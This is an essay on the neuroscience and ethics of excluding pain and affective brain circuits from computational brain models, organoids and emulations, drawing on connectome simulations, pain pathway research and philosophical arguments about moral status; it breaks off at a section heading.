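# Excluding affective and pain circuits from computational models of the brain

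## Brain models, pain and valence

A brain-derived model is a computer model whose structure or parameters come from measurements of a nervous system, such as recordings of its activity, maps of its wiring or scans of its anatomy. Neuroscientists build these models to learn how brains work and, increasingly, to test treatments before giving them to patients. The models have grown quickly, and some people who write about their ethics worry that a sufficiently faithful one could suffer. One safeguard would be to decide in advance which parts of the brain nobody may model.

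The exclusion rule would allow models of the brain regions that handle sensation and movement, but bar models of the circuits that many neuroscientists link to suffering: the insula, the cingulate cortex, the amygdala and the nociceptive pathways, which carry signals of injury. A laboratory could model the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, in as much detail as it liked, but could not build even a crude model of the amygdala, which is best known for its part in fear. The rule is a proposal, and Anders Sandberg, who writes on brain emulation, has suggested something similar. Whether a computer program can feel anything is disputed, and the rule is a precaution in case one can.

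### Four kinds of model

"A model of the visual cortex" can mean very different things. The least brain-like kind is a statistical predictor. Researchers show an animal pictures or films, record its neurons, and train a program, now usually an artificial neural network, to predict how strongly each neuron will fire in response to each picture. The program need not resemble the animal's wiring. Neuroscientists call such a model a digital twin when they fit it to all or part of one individual's brain and use it to predict that brain's activity. A well-known example covers part of the mouse visual cortex. Some want a stricter definition. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports on a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who reserves the term for a model that represents one individual and stays connected to the living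 brain through data.

The next kind starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers slice a preserved brain very thinly, photograph the slices in an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. The result is a table of numbers $A_{ij}$, the count of synapses (contacts) from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a minus sign where the contact is inhibitory. A simulation then gives each neuron a simple rule of behaviour, roughly:

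$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + g\sum_j A_{ij}\,s_j(t)$$

Here $V_i$ is the neuron's voltage, which leaks back towards its resting value at a speed set by $\tau$, while incoming spikes $s_j$ push it up or down. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the fly model Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 used the same parameters for every neuron and a single constant $g$ for the whole brain, found by trial and error. The map gives the number of contacts but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. Neuroscientists still argue over how much wiring alone reveals about function, and The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* covers that debate.

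Detailed biophysical simulations include much of that missing physiology. The modeller divides each neuron's branching structure into many small compartments and computes the flow of ions through each compartment's membrane and the resulting voltage. This takes far more computing and far more data about cell types. For a mammal, the modeller also has to infer most of the wiring because no complete map exists.

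Region-level models go the other way and drop neurons altogether. They divide the brain into some dozens or hundreds of regions and give each one an equation, or a handful, for its average activity $x_i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f(x_i) + G\sum_j C_{ij}\,x_j(t-d_{ij})$$

The function $f$ describes what a region does on its own, $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from region $j$ (usually estimated from a brain scan), $d_{ij}$ is the travel time and $G$ scales all the connections together. The output is a set of slow waves to compare with a scan or a scalp recording. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) classes such models as descriptive rather than executable, which is a little harsh, since they do run forward in time. The exclusion rule is awkward to apply to them, because a region-level model may represent the amygdala as a single fluctuating number, which the rule as worded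 would bar.

A brain emulation is more ambitious than any of these, because it is meant to reproduce the workings of a nervous system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from a simulation, which may match the original's outputs by any means. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal dynamics as the original, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out.

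### What exists in late 2026

Work on the fruit fly is furthest along. A map of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024. Two maps that cover the brain and nerve cord together followed in 2026; the nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. One, with about 160,000 neurons, appeared in *Nature* on 8 June, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reported. The other, of a male, appeared on 3 September and contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

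Shiu's simulation runs on the 2024 map. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread, and the resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. A startup, Eon Systems, has since claimed to drive a virtual fly body with a brain model of over 125,000 neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had published code for the brain model, which builds on Shiu's, but not for the link to the body, which is the new part.

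After the male fly map came out, hobbyists made virtual flies play video games and trade cryptocurrency, and at least one onlooker worried that somebody was torturing them. Mineault replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He has good technical grounds for the first claim. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the creator of the best-known one admitted overtraining it on a single piece of music. His claim that virtual fly brains are not conscious is a view that reading the code cannot settle.

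Behaviour is also a poor guide. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, describes an experiment that joined a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting model walked like a fly but was biologically meaningless. If a virtual animal flinches, the flinch may likewise come entirely from a trained network rather than from any circuit taken from a brain.

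A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has a full wiring map of one. The largest densely reconstructed piece that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest detailed simulation is a biophysical model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced it in November 2025. The simulation is much less certain than the reconstruction. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong, and that a biologically realistic one would need much more experimental data. The insula and the cingulate are parts of the cortex, so the exclusion rule would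 already bar this model unless its builders removed them.

Researchers have simulated as many neurons as the human brain contains, but without a map of a real brain's individual synapses. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann repeats a remark by Thomas Nowotny, a physicist at the University of Sussex, that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, but not simulations of the brain. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on some 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, Asimov Press reports, and the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a simulation with the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on 11.2 million processor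 cores. It also starts from scans, and to save memory the program recomputes its synapses by a fixed procedure whenever it needs them. This is possible only because they are not a record of anyone's actual synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons in it, out of some 16,000 identified cells.

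No emulation of a mouse or a human exists. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most models still omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by substances such as dopamine that changes how whole circuits behave. This is a large omission for a debate about suffering, because many drugs for mood and pain act on this signalling.

### Pain, nociception and suffering

Nociception is the detection and transmission of signals of actual or threatened injury. It can happen without any feeling, as when a surgeon's cut activates the nerve fibres that respond to damage in a patient under general anaesthesia. Pain is the experience, and it can occur without ongoing injury. For example, an amputee can feel pain in a missing hand.

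Pain has an intensity, a place and a quality (burning, stabbing, aching). It also has an unpleasantness, which is how bad it feels. Researchers who want a patient to rate intensity and unpleasantness separately can explain the difference with a standard script, which compares intensity to the loudness of a radio and unpleasantness to how much the sound disturbs the listener. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) read it out before each of their tests in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. The two usually rise together, but the same song at the same volume can be welcome at a party and close to unbearable through a bedroom wall at night. Intensity and unpleasantness can separate further in pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients say they feel pain but do not seem to mind it.

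Valence is the positive or negative character of a state, felt as pleasantness or unpleasantness when the state is conscious. This definition allows for valence that nobody feels, such as a signal that marks a smell as bad and turns an animal away from it without any experience. Affect is the general word for emotions, moods and other states that have valence.

Suffering here means conscious experience with negative valence that the subject cannot end at will. The pain of pressing on a bruise out of curiosity does not count, because the person can stop. Grief, dread, nausea and severe depression do count, and none of them requires an injury signal. The exclusion rule therefore has to cover more than the nociceptive pathways, since excluding those alone would not prevent most kinds of suffering.

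### Where the barred circuits lie

The nociceptive pathways begin with nerve endings in the skin, muscles and organs. They run into the spinal cord and up through the brainstem, largely to the thalamus, a structure near the centre of the brain that relays signals to several areas of cortex. Textbooks describe these pathways as carrying signals about injury, which other structures turn into an experience.

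The insula is an area of cortex folded deep into the side of each hemisphere. The usual account is that it tracks the state of the body (temperature, heartbeat, a full stomach, an aching tooth) and that its front part contributes to how emotions feel. The cingulate cortex is a long strip on the inner face of each hemisphere, curving over the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Its front portion, the anterior cingulate, is often described as the place where pain becomes unpleasant and where the urge to act on it arises. The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of cell groups deep in the front of the temporal lobe, roughly behind the temple. It has a well-established role in learning what to fear, and many researchers think it also marks things as good or bad more generally.

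The last three descriptions rest on a theory that different brain regions handle different aspects of pain. Brain scans of people in pain show a recurring set of active regions that some researchers call the "pain matrix". According to the theory, the sensory areas of cortex in this set register where a pain is and how strong it is, while the insula and the anterior cingulate, perhaps with the amygdala, supply its emotional side. The exclusion rule follows this division almost exactly. It permits the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, even though that region is also part of the pain matrix.

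### Active, necessary, sufficient

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity and shows which regions become more active when people are in pain. Feinstein and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. A region might be active because it produces the unpleasantness of pain, or because it helps dampen the pain, prepare a movement, or direct attention to whatever matters most at that moment. People in pain also tighten the muscles around their eyes, but people with paralysed faces can still feel pain, so a response that accompanies pain isn't necessarily required for it.

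The insula and the anterior cingulate are active in many other situations. Feinstein and colleagues list being shut out of a social gathering, watching someone else in pain, a recent break-up and bereavement. Some researchers have taken the overlap as a sign that these regions underlie both physical and emotional pain, but it fits equally well with the idea that they respond to anything urgent.

A region is necessary for an experience if the experience cannot occur without it. Researchers infer whether a region is necessary from what a person or animal loses or keeps after damage to it. A region is sufficient if its activity alone would produce the experience. Sufficiency is much harder to test. A surgeon can stimulate one spot with an electrode and ask the patient what it feels like, but the rest of the brain is still there and the signal spreads into it.

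The exclusion rule works only if suffering is impossible once all the barred circuits are removed. The circuits do not each have to be necessary for suffering, because the rule removes them together. A patient who has lost both amygdalae and still suffers shows that the amygdala is not necessary, but leaves open whether the suffering depends on the insula or the cingulate. If an amygdala alone is not sufficient for suffering, banning isolated models of it gives up research without preventing harm.

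Lesion evidence also has weaknesses. Damage from strokes and infections does not follow anatomical borders, and it often spares the same region on the other side of the brain. Surviving tissue can take over some functions in the months after an injury. A patient may also still have a feeling but lose the ability to report or react to it. When a person loses a region at thirty, that region has already shaped the rest of the brain for thirty years. A model built to the exclusion rule might lack this influence, unless its builders copied the remaining regions from a brain that contained the excluded one.

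## Proposals to leave out pain and affect, and what they assume

### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg used to run simulations of neural networks. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that one evening, as he shut down his office computer, he realised he was also deleting a network. He decided there was little to regret, because the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on as he crossed the floor. But he thought a complex enough network might deserve some care.

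Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge (2026), he thinks it best to assume that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original has. An emulated mouse would then get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, and pinching its simulated tail would be cruel. Evidence could overturn this assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said he would doubt that an emulation was conscious if its internal electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that it was not conscious, though he found that case closer to worrying.

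He suggested either giving virtual painkillers to an emulation that might suffer or leaving out its pain systems. In these interviews he names no brain regions, and he talks about pain rather than affect in general. The exclusion rule is therefore much broader than his suggestion, and it also applies to models too crude to be called emulations.

Painkillers and omission sound like different safeguards, but in a wiring-based simulation they can come to nearly the same thing. In the connectome equation given earlier, neuron $j$ affects the others only through the term $A_{ij}s_j(t)$. A modeller can silence the neuron by holding $s_j(t)$ at zero, or remove it by deleting its row and column from $A$. Every other neuron receives the same input either way. (Sandberg blurs the two himself, since he described virtual painkillers to Ars Technica as literally leaving out the signals that correspond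 to pain.)

In practice, simulated painkillers limit research much less than omission does, because a researcher can block a signal partly, or only while a simulated injury lasts, and can lift the block to study something that depends on the signal. They are also easier to defeat, because anyone with a copy of the model can switch them off. Their effect depends on where the signal is blocked. Silencing the simulated nerve endings that detect injury would leave the amygdala and the cingulate running with all their other inputs, so the model might still be afraid. Silencing the amygdala's output would leave activity inside it, which would not reassure anyone who thinks the activity itself feels bad.

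The Ars Technica article objects that the approach assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. Sandberg doesn't seem to believe that. In a talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also asked for a decent quality of life for virtual animals. One problem discussed there was that a virtual world might be too boring, which painkillers wouldn't fix.

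In IEET's *The Technological Elimination of Pain is Both Feasible and Possible*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers removing pain from people and "other intelligent systems". Drawing on pain asymbolia, he suggests that what makes pain hurt depends on several brain regions, including part of the insula and the parietal operculum. The exclusion rule would permit the secondary somatosensory cortex, even though it is in the parietal operculum.

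### A deal with artificial agents

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024) make the most developed proposal in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*. They begin with a thought experiment about a baby whose cortex is degenerating. Doctors implant a neuromorphic chip, whose components behave like neurons, and feed it signals from the child's limbs, speech muscles, eyes and ears. The chip learns alongside the child and helps with movement and speech. To do this well, it might also learn to predict what the child feels, so it has counterparts of the amygdala, the anterior cingulate, the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex (behind the forehead, above the eyes) and the central thalamus. Engineers later copy what many such chips have learned into a robot. Since each part of the robot's brain once helped to produce conscious experience in a patient, Benitez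 and colleagues see no reason why the complete brain could not be conscious too.

They then ask which functions the robot needs. Their theory of consciousness centres on a network they call the conductor, which tracks whether brain activity comes from the outside world or from imagination. To count as probably conscious on their test, an agent must behave appropriately and have the right internal networks, including a conductor and an affective component that can override everything else with a signal of "existential threat". They propose a weaker version of the test for agents without the affective component of pain. Such an agent would register where an injury was and how severe, and would know in a symbolic way that injuries are bad, but it would mind them less than a human does, or not at all.

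One reason Benitez and colleagues give for leaving out the affective part of pain is that mass-produced conscious machines could multiply suffering without limit. They also expect machines that think better than people and suffer like people to make strong claims to equal rights, at the expense of humans who already struggle to have their own rights respected. They argue that an outright ban on human-like agents would be hard to enforce worldwide, and dangerous for those who obeyed it while others built military versions. They instead propose a deal in which agents are spared the affective part of pain, keep their pleasures and perhaps gain superhuman intelligence, and in exchange humans keep priority before the law. Agents could earn further rights by good behaviour and could ask to renegotiate. Benitez and colleagues also imagine some agents choosing to suffer a little to understand people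 better.

The deal is strange because one party designs the other and sets the terms before the other exists. Benitez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that humans would first have to agree among themselves.

They also worry that an agent that has never suffered may not really understand suffering and could become a highly functional psychopath, so they want some other source of concern for people in place first. They concede that the unpleasantness of pain is useful because it makes animals protect themselves and learn. But they argue that electronic hardware can run so much faster than neurons that a machine could reason its way out of danger in time, without needing pain as an alarm. That seems plausible for an immediate danger, such as a hand on a hot stove. It is less clear for learning, where the bad feeling may be part of what teaches the animal to avoid the stove in future.

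Their medical evidence on this point confuses two conditions. They treat pain asymbolia as a congenital insensitivity to pain and say that patients often die in childhood. Those deaths occur among people with congenital insensitivity, who feel no pain at all, often because of a fault in the nerves that detect injury. Asymbolia usually follows brain damage in adults. So the deaths are little evidence of what happens to someone who feels pain but doesn't mind it, which is the state they want to give their machines.

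Their anatomy is a bigger problem for the exclusion rule. They accept the usual division between sensory and affective areas and put the anterior cingulate among the affective ones, but they also name it, together with the front of the prefrontal cortex, as a likely location of the conductor. If they are right on both counts, removing the anterior cingulate to prevent suffering would also change the rest of the mind, and might take away some of the machinery of awareness. This would still prevent suffering, but it would not produce the cheerful, clever and fully conscious agent they describe. Their own proposal is to turn down a function, which may or may not have its own brain region. They cite Agarwal and Edelman, whose design for conscious AI without suffering does not depend on brain regions.

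### Rules for living brain tissue

As of October 2026, no law or official guideline appears to contain the exclusion rule or a similar one. The closest debate about oversight concerns brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from human stem cells, and assembloids, several organoids joined so that their neurons connect. Both are living tissue, so some doubts about whether computers can feel don't apply to them.

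Takuya Niikawa and colleagues, in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (2022), proposed a framework based on valence. They think nobody can currently establish whether an organoid is conscious, so they suggest assuming that it is, as a precaution, and asking what kinds of experience it could have, above all how much it could enjoy or suffer. The answer would guide what researchers may do with it. Their framework is similar in spirit to the exclusion rule, but it would regulate the capacity to enjoy or suffer rather than a list of circuits. Someone applying it would probably look for pain or affective circuitry as evidence of that capacity, and could change their mind if the anatomy turned out to be wrong, whereas a fixed list would be harder to correct.

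The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* records three days of discussion among scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates. The participants thought current organoids were probably not sentient, mainly because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers consider essential for consciousness in mammals. They still saw reason for caution, because the largest organoids contain one or two million neurons, about as many as the brain of a bee, an animal that scientists increasingly regard as possibly sentient. The participants suggested comparing organoids with animals of known capacities, watching for sustained rhythmic activity and for signs that the tissue represents its own internal state, and setting thresholds of size, complexity or function that would trigger an ethical review.

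None of these proposed warning signs is an affective or pain circuit, which is surprising because one assembloid already models the pathway that carries injury signals to the cortex. A rule based on total size could allow a small assembloid of pain circuits while blocking a large and probably harmless piece of visual cortex. A circuit-based rule could fit into the 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which sort experiments into those that scientists need only report, those that need specialist review and those that are forbidden. A future edition could move tissue with affective circuits up a level without banning it.

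The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published a statement on brain data and AI on 8 September 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* defines its scope as the devices, data pipelines, models and business practices that collect people's neural data and use it to infer or influence their mental states. The group did not take up whether a model built from this data could itself be harmed.

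### Conscious beings without affect

Even if the exclusion rule works and a permitted model cannot suffer, it doesn't follow that a laboratory may do whatever it likes with the model. That would also require the premise that only valence matters morally, so that a being to which nothing feels good or bad cannot be wronged.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues against this premise in *Reality+* (2022) with a thought experiment about Vulcans, a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans consciously see, hear, think and pursue projects, but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, consciousness gives a being moral status even if it will never feel happiness or suffering.

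A defender of the valence view can accept the conclusion and try to explain away the horror. Every creature we have met that plans and talks also has feelings, so we may be unable to imagine a Vulcan without unknowingly giving it some. It is also hard to picture a mind that pursues projects but finds nothing satisfying or disappointing. If wanting something depends on affect, the being Chalmers describes could not exist, and a real creature without affect would not act.

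In *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* (2023), Luke Roelofs agrees that the valence view is probably too narrow but thinks that counting every kind of consciousness is too broad. On this account, consciousness matters only if it gives its subject reasons to act. A Vulcan that wants to finish a proof has something to lose if somebody kills it, while a being that only experienced patches of colour, and cared about none of them, would not. This seems to capture what is troubling about the commuter's choice, since the example depends mostly on the Vulcan's unfinished projects.

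An isolated model of visual cortex, if it were conscious, would be more like the being with its patches of colour than like a Vulcan. Nobody could wrong it on Roelofs's account, but they might on Chalmers's. A complete mouse emulation with the barred circuits removed is a harder case. It might still seek and avoid things, so following the rule would not make it obviously acceptable to delete the mouse without good reason.

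*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) asks what would still be wrong with creating emulated minds if their makers had already found ways to limit suffering. Chomanski's answer is that an emulation would be at its owner's mercy. He defines one party as vulnerable to another when it needs something in order to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulation clearly fits this definition because it depends on its owner for its hardware, its surroundings and its continued existence. Creating one can still be permissible in his view. He imagines a genie who offers a man complete control over a child that would otherwise never be born, and argues that accepting is permissible in a world where everyone reliably acts justly but wrong in a world of sadists. The difference depends on the institutions that restrain the person in control, and removing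 circuits from a model does not change those institutions.

These objections count against treating the exclusion rule as a complete ethics of brain models. They don't count against using it to prevent suffering, which nearly everyone agrees is bad, whatever else they think is bad. They also weaken the bargain that Benitez and colleagues propose, because if a Vulcan's life matters as much as a human's, freedom from pain is a poor reason for giving the Vulcan fewer rights. Benitez and colleagues themselves say that pain is only one dimension of suffering, and that moral standing depends on a mixture of sentience, intelligence and the capacity to suffer.

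### Livestock that mind pain less

In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed a version of the rule for real animals. He argued that if factory farming is going to continue, farmers should replace their animals with ones genetically engineered to suffer less. He drew on the theory that the sensory and affective sides of pain are separable, and on experiments with genetically altered mice that still reacted to a painful stimulus but seemed less bothered by it afterwards. An animal like that could still pull its foot away from something sharp. Shriver thought everyone concerned with animal welfare should support the change, even those who would rather abolish factory farms, because it would be better than leaving the same farms full of animals that suffer.

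Many people recoil from this. The philosopher Paul Thompson had described the same reaction a year earlier to a strain of blind hens that seemed to cope better with crowding than sighted ones. Most people feel that breeding blind hens for crowded sheds wrongs the hens, even though it looks like an improvement if welfare is all that matters. One proposed explanation is that it violates the hens' integrity, a wholeness proper to their kind, even if they feel no worse. Bernice Bovenkerk and colleagues examined this idea in *Brave New Birds* (2002).

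The usual answer is that nobody has taken anything from the animal. A hen bred blind never had sight to lose, and if the breeder had chosen differently, a different hen would have hatched. Clare Palmer raised this point against Thompson in 2011 as the non-identity problem, the puzzle of whether an act can harm someone who would not otherwise have existed. The argument applies easily to brain models, since a model of sensory cortex built without an amygdala never had one, and the animal that supplied the data still has its own.

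A breeder of dogs that can hardly breathe could give the same answer, that those particular dogs would not otherwise exist, and few people would accept it. But those dogs have a bad life, while Shriver's animals and the rule's models are supposed to have a less bad one, or none, so it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed by lacking the capacity to be hurt.

The answer is weakest for an emulation of a particular person. Someone who has her brain scanned in the hope of living on would have a complaint that the hen does not if the engineers left out half her emotional life. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations which people would have a duty to look after, and deliberate damage would seem to create no less of a duty. Removing some affective circuits and keeping others could also leave a model worse off than removing none, because the model would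 have deficits and might still have the negative valence needed to feel bad about them. Gizmodo quotes a warning by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose own account of suffering centres on how a system represents itself, that the first conscious machines would have all kinds of deficits and would experience them.

### The loss of pleasure

Benitez and colleagues want their agents to keep feeling pleasure, but if the exclusion rule prevented suffering by removing affect, it would remove pleasure too. The amygdala, insula and cingulate all respond to good things as well as bad ones, and a model confined to sensory and motor regions would also lack most of the circuits that neuroscientists associate with reward.

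How much this matters depends on a long-standing dispute in ethics. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy that absence, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On his view, the models lose nothing under the rule. A classical utilitarian would count the missing pleasure as a loss, and an enormous one if very large numbers of emulations could have very good lives.

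For the models that laboratories are likely to build, losing pleasure probably matters little on either view. Researchers run a model to test it, damage it, drug it and start again, and they have little reason to give it pleasant experiences. The case for keeping pleasure is much stronger for a long-lived emulation with something like a life of its own, because the rule would remove most of what could make that life worth having.

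## The pathways that carry injury signals to the brain

Leaving out the nociceptive pathways seems to be the most direct way to keep a brain model from being hurt, because without them injury signals cannot reach it in the normal way. How much this protects the model depends on what these pathways contribute to pain and what the rest of the brain adds.

### From the skin to the spinal cord

When someone touches a hot pan, the heat activates nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to extreme temperatures, strong pressure, irritating chemicals and tissue damage. Their cell bodies sit in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters beside the spinal cord, and each neuron has one branch that runs out to the skin and another that enters the cord. Some nociceptors have Aδ fibres, which have a thin insulating sheath and conduct signals quickly, while others have C fibres, which have no sheath and conduct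 slowly. This is why a burn often produces a sharp pain and then, a moment later, a duller, longer-lasting one.

Both kinds of fibre end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter, which anatomists divide into layers. According to *Anatomo-physiological basis and applied techniques of electrical neuromodulation in chronic pain*, Aδ fibres climb three or four segments of the cord before ending in layers I, II or V, while C fibres usually climb one segment and end in layer II. *Neuropeptide Y-expressing dorsal horn inhibitory interneurons gate spinal pain and itch signalling* reports that only about 1% of dorsal horn neurons are projection neurons, which send signals on to the brain. Nearly all the others are interneurons, which connect locally and largely determine how strong the outgoing signal is.

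### How the dorsal horn turns a signal up or down

In 1965 Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall proposed that the dorsal horn works like a gate. Signals from light touch travel along thicker Aβ fibres, which excite inhibitory interneurons that suppress the neurons passing injury signals upwards. This would explain why rubbing a bumped elbow helps. Neuroscientists have since revised the details, but they still think the dorsal horn depends on a balance of excitation and inhibition. When the balance fails, a person can develop allodynia, pain from something harmless such as the brush of a sleeve.

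Ginsberg, Lempka and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms for dysregulation of excitatory-inhibitory balance underlying allodynia in dorsal horn*, modelled how this failure happens. They did not simulate individual neurons. Each population of similar neurons has one average voltage and one firing rate, and the simplest version has just two populations: an excitatory one, $E$, that drives the projection neurons, and an inhibitory one, $I$, that restrains it. Touch fibres firing at a rate $f_A$ excite both. Once the circuit settles, the voltage of $E$ differs from its resting value by

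$$\Delta V_E = g_{AE}\,f_A - g_{IE}\,f_I$$

where $f_I$ is the firing rate of the inhibitory population and the $g$ terms are connection strengths. If $E$ starts to fire when $\Delta V_E$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, a healthy circuit has to satisfy

$$\theta < g_{AE}\,f_A < \theta + g_{IE}\,f_I$$

for ordinary touch, which Ginsberg and colleagues take to be a rate of 10 to 20 spikes a second. The left-hand inequality means that touch alone would set off the pain signal if nothing held it back. They include it because rodents develop allodynia when experimenters destroy certain inhibitory neurons. The right-hand inequality means that inhibition normally does hold the signal back.

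Many combinations of connection strengths meet these conditions. Ginsberg and colleagues sampled some of them and calculated the smallest change to each that would produce allodynia. They did the same for a three-population circuit for pain from gentle pressure and a four-population circuit for pain from brushing. The changes were mostly of two types. In "release", the inhibitory neurons fire less, so $f_I$ falls. In "escape", the excitatory neurons respond more strongly to touch or less strongly to inhibition, so $g_{AE}$ rises or $g_{IE}$ falls. The more likely type depended on the circuit's layout and starting connection strengths, so two patients with the same symptom may have different faults.

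Experiments on injured animals fit this picture. *Functional Reorganization of Local Circuit Connectivity in Superficial Spinal Dorsal Horn* reports that one to two weeks after a nerve injury, excitatory neurons in layer II received about 86% less inhibitory input on the injured side than on the other. In *Multiscale Computer Model of the Spinal Dorsal Horn*, Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2022) built a more detailed model from individual simulated neurons and also found that quite different connection strengths could produce the same normal behaviour.

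Ginsberg and colleagues use sustained firing in $E$ as a proxy for pain. This is sensible in a study of the spinal cord, but a patient feels pain only after the signal reaches the brain, which the model does not include. The exclusion rule would still bar the model, even though its simplest version consists of two voltages and three connection strengths.

### Two routes to the brain

The projection neurons send their axons across the cord and up to the brain in several bundles. One of these, the spinothalamic tract, leads to the thalamus, which passes the signal to the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex. According to *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, this route supplies the sensory component of pain.

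The spinoparabrachial route leads to the parabrachial nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes some of its neurons as a general alarm system that responds to many threats besides injury. These neurons connect directly to the central nucleus of the amygdala and, through the thalamus, to the insula. Animals use their signals to learn what to fear, and the same neurons help keep an injured animal oversensitive to pain. The parabrachial nucleus can also trigger escape through its connections to other parts of the brainstem, without involving higher regions, so running away from a harmful stimulus is weak evidence of felt pain.

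In practice the routes overlap. *Neuronal physiology of amygdala neurons in the context of injury and pain* describes another route to the amygdala, from the thalamus and the cortex, which carries injury signals mixed with information from other senses. A narrower rule that barred only the spinoparabrachial route would therefore still let injury signals reach the amygdala. The exclusion rule bars both routes. Oddly, this means a laboratory may model the somatosensory cortex, which registers where a burn is, but not the pathway that delivers the signal to it.

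### A pain pathway grown in a dish

In April 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University reported a living model of the route through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex. *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the researchers turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells, then grew these into four kinds of organoid resembling the dorsal root ganglion, the dorsal spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each organoid was less than 2.5 millimetres across and contained close to a million cells. The researchers lined them up in that order. About 100 days later the organoids had fused into a sausage-shaped assembloid about a centimetre long, and waves of spontaneous activity had begun to travel from the sensory end to the cortical end.

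The team then applied capsaicin, the chemical that makes chili peppers burn, to the sensory organoid and measured the activity of all four organoids. The methods listed on Stanford's licensing page are calcium imaging, which shows active neurons as changes in fluorescence, and recordings from electrodes placed outside the cells. The sensory neurons responded immediately, and the activity spread through the spinal and thalamic organoids to the cortical one.

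The researchers also altered Nav1.7, a sodium channel that is abundant on peripheral sensory neurons and scarce elsewhere. Some people inherit a version that makes mild warmth feel scalding, and assembloids with a hypersensitive version produced more frequent waves. People without a working channel cannot feel pain in the ordinary way. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons surprisingly still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the synchronised waves through the rest of the assembloid disappeared.

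Pașca says that the assembloid feels no pain, because it lacks the other brain regions that make pain unpleasant. Guo-li Ming, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in NHPR's *Pain pathway in a dish could aid search for new analgesic drugs* (2025) that people have two major pain pathways and the assembloid has only one. Kirsty Bannister, a pain neuroscientist at Imperial College London, agrees that it cannot model the experience of pain. She told Sitaraman, in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish*, that she would like a version that includes the signals the brain sends down to the spinal cord.

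Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference were reassured by the lack of connections between thalamus and cortex in organoids. But the Stanford team grew such a connection, although only as one link in a very small relay.

### Charo's argument

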